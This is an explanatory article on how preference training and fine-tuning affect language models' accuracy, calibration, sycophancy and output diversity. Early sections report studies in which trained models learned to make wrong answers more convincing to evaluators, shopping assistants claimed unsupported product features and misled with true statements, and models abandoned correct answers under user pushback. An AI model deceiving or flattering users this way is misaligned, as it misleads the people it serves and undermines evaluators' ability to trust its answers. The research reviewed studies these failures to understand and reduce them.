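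During RLHF, the language model received only the start of each passage because the code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can process 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer, and about 86–88% did not. For most questions, the model could therefore only guess and make the guess sound well supported.

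When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But their trained models chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before RLHF, the original project's model had answered B 88.5% of the time.

They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward, giving both the language model and the reward model the full passages. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, and they also had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

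Chandna and colleagues also tried the new model and prompts with the shortened passages, because the rerun had changed several things at once. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not improve much, but it does not fully explain why the original model lost accuracy while gaining reward. The critique's summary nonetheless attributes this entirely to the missing information. The new prompts also describe a checker that marks which quotations occur in the passage for the reward model, and annotators often have no such help.

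The rerun covered one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators. It shows that RLHF can improve accuracy on this task, but it did not test whether people would still accept more of the remaining wrong answers. The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

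In a published reply, the original team said that the flawed supervision was deliberate. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate annotators who have no time to check a long article, and they noted that widely used training software often shortens texts. They maintained that the deception was unintended because they had never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people, but accepted that researchers could disagree about what counts as unintended.

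The reply gives a plausible reason for the design, but the original paper does not discuss the missing passages, and few readers would have assumed from "standard RLHF pipeline" that they were missing. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without a passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, although that model did receive part of one.

The experiment is most useful as a test of the situation Lang and colleagues analysed, in which whoever gives the reward cannot see what makes an answer right. Under those conditions, training made wrong answers more convincing to careful, fairly well-paid people. The experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has access to the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead.

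### Assistants trained to satisfy shoppers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that missing information could not explain all of the false claims in their experiment. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to their truth. The researchers tested Llama models as shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In each scenario, a shopper wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the products' prices. The researchers told the assistant in some scenarios that the cheapest product had the feature, in others that it lacked the feature, and in the rest they didn't say. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

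| Information given to the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

There were 1,200 scenarios of each kind, so the information given to the assistant supported about 73% of its positive claims before RLHF but only 39% afterwards.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had become worse at recognising the facts. They asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and treated the probability of its answer as a measure of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" compares these probabilities, $p$, with the claims the model makes to the shopper, $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

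$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the claims and the probabilities. The index is near 0 when the claims closely follow the probabilities and near 1 when they are unrelated. A model that consistently claimed the opposite would also score near 0, so the researchers check the sign of $r$ to detect lying. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that RLHF reduced the model's tendency to report the facts more than it confused the model about them.

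The correlation tends to be low when a model makes nearly the same claim every time, so a simple habit of saying yes could raise the index. The counts in the table are the stronger evidence because they do not depend on any theory about the model's beliefs.

Users were more satisfied after RLHF, and over 80% of responses earned the top rating. But unverified claims increased by 55.6% and paltering by 57.8%, as measured by an AI judge. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. On the researchers' scale of how well users' purchases served them, a paltering response lowered the score by 0.49 points before RLHF and by 0.89 points afterwards.

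The effect was much smaller outside shopping. Paltering increased by 7.9% across 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant, and by 4.1% on political questions. Both the shopping scenarios and the RLHF models came from the team's earlier work, so the largest effects probably reflect conditions close to those in training. The counts of rhetoric are less certain than the counts of false claims, because people barely agreed on which responses contained rhetoric. The AI judge matched the majority view in 70–90% of cases.

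The goal is also unusually narrow, because it rewards shoppers' satisfaction before they can find out what they have bought. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged honesty as well, so they at least had a reason to penalise a false claim they noticed.

### Confidence that does not match accuracy

Reward models, like annotators, can favor a confident tone. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models systematically score high-confidence answers higher, regardless of quality. Training on such a reward pushes a language model to express certainty whether or not it is right.

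Preference training can also distort the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, as Slocum and colleagues predicted from the theory. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain why SFT should do less damage. Suppose the correct answer is A for 70% of questions that look alike to the model, and B for the rest. SFT minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer:

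$$-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the probability the model gives to A. This is lowest at $q=0.7$, so the model's confidence matches how often it is right. A reward of one point for each correct answer has an average of $0.7q+0.3(1-q)$, which is highest when $q=1$. The model then gives A with complete confidence and is wrong 30% of the time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect but does not aim for 0.7.

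To test this, Xie and colleagues trained three copies of a version of Qwen3-4B that had already been through reinforcement learning, using seven benchmark tasks with known answers. They trained one copy with SFT, one with DPO, and one with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave its answer. For maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave "Yes".

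The next table includes the expected calibration error and AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 0.809 |
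| After DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 0.785 |

SFT clearly did best. The results only partly support the claim in Xie and colleagues' abstract that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Both methods lowered calibration error. The researchers attribute this to higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always certain is better calibrated when it is right more often. Only DPO lowered the ranking score, which fell most on maths problems, from 0.773 to 0.629.

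Since the starting model was already poorly calibrated, the experiment mainly shows that SFT improves calibration more than GRPO or DPO does. It does not show that preference training damages a well-calibrated model. All three copies were trained on the same kinds of task as the test used, so the improvement may not extend to other subjects.

To show why the repair is useful, Xie and colleagues also built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence falls below a chosen threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because the model's confidence was almost always close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%, so the developer could control how cautious the system was.

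*Forward versus Backward* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a loss. Before DPO, a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors when it checked its work. After two versions of DPO, it flagged 44.7% and 46.3%, although it had become more accurate. The paper suggests that learning from pairs in which the preferred answer is marked as correct may have raised the model's confidence in general. A less worrying explanation for some of the drop could be that training removed the errors that were easiest to notice.

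### Sycophancy from data that looks neutral

A model can also give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study first answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The open model OLMo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Later training with verifiable rewards barely changed the rate.

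The developers built the DPO data without having people choose the preferred answers. For nearly half of the 260,000 pairs, they automatically labelled an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models.

The preferred answers were no more sycophantic than the rejected ones. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred 10.6% of the time. These comparisons favoured correcting a mistaken user, whereas Shapira and colleagues' theory attributes sycophancy to comparisons that favour agreeing with one.

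Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. If a model $C$ writes every preferred answer and a model $R$ writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give answer $y$. DPO then moves the model in training towards whatever $C$ does more often than $R$, and this can include behaviour that never appears in the training pairs.

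The researchers tested this by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training on only the Qwen pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, produced a rate of 0.6%, compared with 12% before DPO.

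Many preference pairs each contributed a little to the increase in sycophancy. The researchers used a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour to find the pairs most likely to be responsible, but removing 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full increase. Someone checking the pairs one by one could therefore find nothing wrong with a dataset that makes a model much more sycophantic.

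The contrast between preferred and rejected answers mattered, because SFT on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that learn from both kinds of answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

DPO does not always increase sycophancy. The original DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B used an AI judge and answers from many models, and it slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues used the same prompts with answers from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. They suggest choosing preferred and rejected answers from models with similar rates of sycophancy.

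The study covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. Because the models began each conversation with a correct answer, the test also could not measure whether the model with the 0.6% rate would reject corrections even when the user is right.

### Warmer models that make more mistakes

Training a model to write in a friendlier style can also reduce its accuracy, even when the training doesn't use comparisons between answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping their meaning. They then used SFT to train five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies.

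The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, below the range of 10 to 30 given in the paper's abstract. Their disadvantage grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to about 11 when users stated a false belief.

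To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models scored nearly the same as before on tests of general knowledge and maths, except that Llama 8B's general knowledge score dropped, so they had not simply lost ability.

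However, the training may have taught some sycophancy directly, rather than as a side effect of a warmer tone. The rewritten replies also contained more validating language, which can overlap with agreement.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that annotators may reward warmth over correctness, so preference training could produce the same trade-off. They did not test this, but they did show that training on example answers can make a model less accurate without any preference data. The drop in truthfulness that Li and colleagues measured also came mainly from SFT. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot therefore cannot show, by itself, that annotators' preferences caused a loss of accuracy.

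### Training that rewards accuracy

Preference-based fine-tuning can improve accuracy when the training signal depends on the facts. Two examples are the passage-reading rerun by Chandna and colleagues, which used a reward model trained on general human preferences, and InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA.

Wen and colleagues also tested an ideal reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. But approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the argument, so the model often supported its answers poorly and left evaluators unsure. Readers gain less from a correct answer when they cannot tell that it is right, which is a reason to reward sound explanations too.

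The experiment by Xie and colleagues gives more recent figures. The table shows how DPO on tasks with known answers changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy.

| Task | Before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing how a passage continues | 79.6% | 89.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 84.4% | 89.2% |
| Sorting news articles by topic | 85.6% | 89.5% |
| Common-sense questions | 78.2% | 81.8% |
| Maths word problems | 92.5% | 93.8% |
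| Trivia, with documents supplied | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| Trivia, from memory | 54.2% | 53.3% |

The average error rate fell from 21.8% to 18.7%, and errors in choosing how a passage continues fell by almost half. Accuracy improved most where the model had to choose between a few given answers, but fell slightly on trivia. This fits the reweighting formula, because preferring one of the model's usual answers over another does little to supply a correct answer it rarely produces.

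Long answers usually mix true and false claims, and a preference for one whole answer over another does not identify which claims were wrong. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this with preference pairs that contain the same claims and differ only in confidence. The model first writes an answer, breaks it into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. A second model revises the scores and the reasoning behind them, lowering confidence in incorrect claims and raising it in correct ones. The revised version becomes the preferred answer, so training rewards better calibration without rewarding a change of subject or style.

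Another approach is to correct the reward itself. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* proposes two methods. The first trains the reward model to favour confidence only when the answer is good, and the second adjusts the reward scores during PPO. Both reduced calibration error while maintaining accuracy.

Better confidence scores also let a developer remove doubtful claims before the user sees them, as *Think Through Uncertainty* proposes. Suppose 15 of an answer's 20 claims are true, and the four claims with the lowest confidence are three false ones and one true one. Removing those four raises the share of true claims from 75% to 87.5%, but the user loses a true claim. The share alone doesn't reflect that loss, so researchers also need to count how many true claims remain.

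## Training experiments on the diversity of answers

Training a model to be more accurate usually concentrates its answers on fewer options. This helps when a question has one correct answer, but is less helpful when many answers would be good, as with a request for a joke about coffee, or when reasonable people disagree. Researchers call this mode collapse because the model keeps returning to the mode, or most probable answer.

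In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model for short stories beginning "Without a goodbye". The three they printed were all about a woman called Elara who vanishes, leaving a cold side of the bed. The stories differed in wording but hardly in meaning. Variety of wording, meaning and viewpoint can change separately, and training may increase one while reducing another.

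### The first comparison of training stages

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made the first stage-by-stage comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned two base models to summarise text and follow instructions, then compared the models' answers after SFT and after RLHF. Slides by Kirk and Mediratta list measures of diversity in form, content and logic (whether answers contradict each other). The team compared answers to the same prompt and to different prompts. Comparing answers to different prompts can reveal habits such as opening every reply with the same phrase.

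RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT models, and their advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data. But their answers were significantly less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that Kirk and colleagues found this drop in variety in summaries but saw no meaningful difference in instruction following.

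A comparison between RLHF and SFT also can't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of each training stage in a controlled series of models. SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the spread of the model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished answers.

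### Where OLMo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through OLMo 3, whose developers published the model at each stage of training. Three training routes start from the same base model with 7 billion parameters:

- Think reasons before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards came next.
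- Instruct answers directly. It starts from Think's SFT version and goes through more SFT, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, before its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO, and uses only reinforcement learning. It has six versions, trained with different rewards.

The researchers gave each model 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories, and generated 16 answers to each prompt. They removed the reasoning and measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between the final answers. The table shows how much diversity each stage added or removed, as a share of the base model's.

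| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think model lost most of the variety in its answers during SFT, when it learned to imitate two teachers. Training on preference pairs with DPO then had little effect on variety, probably because not much was left. On the Instruct route, more variety remained after SFT, and DPO removed over a third of it.

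Instruct's diversity after SFT was 38% below the base model's, but it had risen during Instruct's own training. Instruct began from Think's SFT version, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and further SFT raised this to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources is the likely reason. But the new examples also left out the reasoning and added tasks such as calling software functions, so the study does not isolate the effect of the sources.

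Human annotators' preferences are unlikely to be the direct cause of the 23% loss after DPO, because the Instruct pairs appear to be the largely machine-labelled ones that Blank and colleagues linked to sycophancy.

Variety of wording often rose as variety of meaning fell. In creative writing, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise may be because base models tend to repeat themselves within a text, which would lower the starting score, but the tuned model was clearly writing similar stories in different words.

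The evidence on diversity of viewpoint is less clear. On PRISM's questions about contested values, Think's answers had 78% less variety of meaning than the base model's. A classifier that checks whether answers contradict each other still found more contradiction than agreement among Think's answers, but not among Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of positions or incoherence, nor which viewpoints had disappeared.

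They also treat a 79% loss of diversity on TruthfulQA as a loss of perspectives. But TruthfulQA's questions have correct answers, so agreement among answers is harmful there only if the model settles on a misconception. This seems to have happened, because taking the most common of 16 answers scored lower than taking a single answer.

Switching off Think's reasoning reduced accuracy by 18% on grade-school maths and 32% on harder geometry problems, but it did not restore the lost variety. The narrowing therefore seems to come from what the model learned in training, rather than from reasoning before each answer.

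### Causes other than preference comparisons

Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces diversity the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, leaving 40–79% of TruthfulQA questions with answers that all meant the same thing. The OLMo 3 results suggest that studies can reach different conclusions because the effect of DPO depends on how much diversity remains after SFT.

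Verifiable rewards can also narrow the range of a model's answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks reduced the number of different answers, even on questions the model had not yet solved, where trying something new would help. Concentrating on successful answers to some questions apparently made the model explore less on others.

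RL-Zero kept far more of the base model's diversity, though the amount depended on the reward. Versions trained to follow formatting instructions kept 99% on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. But RL-Zero also improved less in other ways, solving 50–61% of grade-school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

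Some loss of diversity is desirable because it comes from removing wrong answers. A base model that gives ten different wrong answers to a sum is more diverse than a model that always gives the right one. To separate the removal of errors from genuine narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all answers and among only the correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. If diversity falls by 0.20 overall and by 0.12 among correct answers, for example, they count 60% of the fall as genuine narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of errors.

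Genuine narrowing, as opposed to the removal of mistakes, made up 83% of the fall in diversity on instructions with checkable requirements and 57–64% on maths. For programming, it made up 38% on one test (MBPP) and under 10% on another (HumanEval). Critics who say training reduces variety and those who reply that it merely removes mistakes can therefore both be right, depending on the task.

Varied answers are useful when a user can generate several. On grade-school maths, choosing the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were almost identical. On HumanEval, Think scored higher than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but Instruct scored higher when only one of 16 attempts had to succeed (98.2% against 95.7%).

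For stories, Think and Instruct lost variety but gained much in quality. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time.

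Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety is useful only among good answers, and that preference-tuned models can produce more of this useful variety. They gave Llama and Tülu models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two valid programs counted as different if they returned different results for any test input.

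Preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among their valid programs than SFT models did, but they also produced many more valid programs. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs, all distinct, while a preference-tuned model writes 24, 16 of them distinct. A third of the second model's programs are duplicates, but the user still has six more distinct programs to choose from.

This is a good argument against measuring diversity without checking quality, but the gain in diversity may not come from preference comparisons. On programming tasks, the gain over SFT was large for models trained with reinforcement learning and not statistically significant for DPO. The reinforcement learning models appear to be versions of Tülu 3, which was also trained on verifiable rewards. The formula as printed also counts two programs as different when only one of them works, so the exact size of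 the gain is hard to interpret.

For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues used an AI judge and multiplied the difference between two stories by the quality score of each. If both stories have a quality of 0.5 and a difference of 0.6, the result is 0.15. If quality rises to 0.8 and the difference falls to 0.4, the result rises to 0.26, although the stories are more alike. DPO and reinforcement learning both raised this combined score but lowered the measure of difference alone. Higher quality with less variety benefits someone who wants one good story, but it may not benefit a magazine that receives thousands of them.

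### A preference for familiar text

Human preferences could still cause some of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to typicality bias, annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

To measure familiarity, they use the probability that a base model gives an answer, since a base model learns which text is common. They write the reward as

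$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. If $\alpha$ is zero, familiarity has no effect on the reward.

The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token was rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer whose average log-probability was one standard deviation higher had 42–47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

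They also checked four other preference datasets, with 2,500 pairs from each. The preferred answer was the more probable one 4–12 percentage points more often than chance. These comparisons did not control for correctness. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one dataset, so the bias may not be only human. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly it prefers predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

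The HelpSteer result is good evidence that helpfulness ratings and typicality are related, but weaker evidence that raters are biased toward typical answers. People may reasonably prefer the clearer or more complete of two equally correct answers. Longer answers may also have a higher average probability because their later words are easier to predict, so some of the effect could be a preference for length.

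If the bias is real, the reweighting formula shows how training amplifies it. Substituting the biased reward gives

$$\pi_\beta(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}=\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)^{1+\alpha\beta}\,e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(y)}$$

because $e^{\alpha\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)}$ is the same as $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)^{\alpha\beta}$. Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant, so training raises each starting probability to the power $1+\alpha\beta$ and rescales.

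Suppose three equally good jokes, from most to least familiar, have starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\alpha\beta=1$. Squaring these probabilities and dividing by the sum of the squares, 0.46, gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At $\alpha\beta=4$, the most familiar joke has a probability of 0.97. This concentration can happen even if every annotator agrees, whereas majority amplification requires them to disagree.

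The estimates of $\alpha$ do not fit directly into this formula because it uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the researchers measured the average per token. For answers with $T$ tokens, an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of $0.57/T$. The formula therefore predicts strong sharpening for short answers and much milder sharpening for long ones. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 50, the exponent is about 2.4 for a 20-token joke but only 1.1 for a 200-token answer.

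Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but they did not compare models trained on preferences with and without the bias. Their test of Tülu 3 70B also points to other causes. On a poetry task, the diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so more than two thirds of the loss came before any preference training.

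### Fine-tuning can narrow or widen a model's answers

SFT teaches a model to imitate examples, so its effect on the variety of answers should depend on how varied the examples are. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by fine-tuning 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, with each set divided equally among 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics.

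The same researchers found that fine-tuning reduced variety more in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, stories became more varied with size among base models but less varied with size among fine-tuned ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely. The companies' fine-tuned models had gone through more than one kind of training, but the pattern also appeared in the researchers' own models after SFT alone.

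Skobelev and colleagues show that SFT can also correct how varied a model's answers are. They measure the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divide the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. In the example of the three jokes, training raises the chance of a match from 46% to 65%.

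An imperfect model can err in either direction. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the possible answers, $q$ the model's probabilities, and $b$ the average error $\mathbb{E}[q]-p$ over repeated training runs. The expected gap in the chance of a match is

$$\mathbb{E}\|q\|^2-\|p\|^2=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q)}_{\ge 0}+\underbrace{\|b\|^2}_{\ge 0}+2\,p\cdot b$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is the total variance of the model's probabilities between runs. The last term is negative when the model underestimates the most common answers. If people split 70/30 and the model always splits 50/50, two people's answers match 58% of the time and two of the model's answers match only 50% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between these two chances is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$. With a KL divergence of 0.01, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, so a model that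 closely learns the human answers must also learn roughly how varied they are.

To test this on real opinions, they asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three social surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models initially had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. They then trained the models with SFT on real respondents' answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on every survey. With too few examples, the gap could widen, and one model's ratio on a US survey rose to 2.22 before recovering.

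A repeat of the experiment used human solutions to programming problems. Two Gemma models began with less variety than the human solutions and two Qwen models with more, and SFT moved all four towards the human level. Some loss of variety in fine-tuned models therefore comes from the examples developers choose, and better examples can reverse it.

The chance of a match measures how spread out opinions are, not what they are. If 70% of people answer "yes", a model that answers "no" 70% of the time has a perfect ratio. The method also needs human answers that represent the intended population, which are easier to find for surveys than for open-ended conversations.

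Training on varied examples may have benefits besides more varied answers. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) found that models given diverse examples in SFT performed better after the same reinforcement learning than models given examples that resembled one another.

### What the remedies recover and cost

Developers can try to restore variety when they prompt a finished model, during preference training, or during the original training. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works during preference training, adding a reward for novelty to RLHF. The table compares it with the prompting method verbalized sampling (Zhang and colleagues) and with annotation-anchored training (Springer and colleagues). The studies used different tests and measures, so the sizes of their gains are not directly comparable.

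| Remedy | Variety recovered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | Tülu 3 70B kept 67% of the base model's diversity on poems, against 24% with an ordinary prompt | Several answers for each one used |
| Curiosity-driven RLHF | 6–18% more diversity than ordinary RLHF, in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters | Changes to preference training |
| Annotation-anchored training | 56–85% of the gap between SFT and base models on stories | Labels throughout the original training text |

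Verbalized sampling is a way of prompting a model for more varied answers, and it needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that a varied set is the most typical reply to a request for a distribution, whereas the most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most familiar joke. When asked to name a US state, models kept answering California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to list states with probabilities, its numbers were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

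A fine-tuned model can still produce many of the answers it rarely gives by default. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot restore diversity only by changing how a model is used after training. However, they tested switching off the model's reasoning and did not test asking it for several answers at once.

Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers rather than for their probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 with a request for a list, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

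*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a simple request for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them with the simple request, when allowed up to 100 answers, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. The position of the instruction seems to explain most of this gap, because GPT-4o covered only 76.3% when the simple request was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions.

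Verbalized sampling takes more computation and time when the user needs only one answer. It sometimes lowered the quality of answers from less capable models, while more capable models gained more variety from it.

Diversity-aware preference training builds variety into the model, so users don't have to ask for it. Developers can add a reward for novelty, and they can also change the comparisons the model learns from. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that keeps rare but high-quality answers when selecting training data, and another that gives unusual answers more weight in training. Both counter typicality bias by reducing the penalty for unfamiliar answers. They still need a reliable judge of quality, since some unusual answers are bad.

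Annotation-anchored training goes back further, to the text from which the base model learns. Springer and colleagues split the choice of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

The label $z$ describes what the answer is about, such as its topic, place and characters. $R$ gives the probability of each label, and $Q$ describes how to write an answer that fits the label. During the original training, an AI model adds labels to passages of text. During SFT, the model learns to write answers from labels but receives no training signal on the labels, so its choice of subject should stay as varied as before. When a user asks for a story, the model first generates a label, such as a location in Baghdad, then writes a story to match it.

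The 85% recovery was for the largest model tested, which had 2.5 billion parameters. Recovery was 73% for the smallest model and 56% for the middle one. Average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT. But adding labels only during SFT left diversity close to that of ordinary SFT, so a developer can't apply the full method to an existing base model. Springer and colleagues tested the method only after SFT, and later preference training could still teach the model to favour familiar labels or familiar ways of writing about them.

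## Experiments that change who the annotators are

Annotators often disagree, and some of their disagreement correlates with gender, politics or ethnicity. Recruiting different annotators may therefore produce a different model. Researchers can test this by having several groups rate the same answers, training a separate model on each group's ratings, and comparing the models.

### Separate models for separate groups

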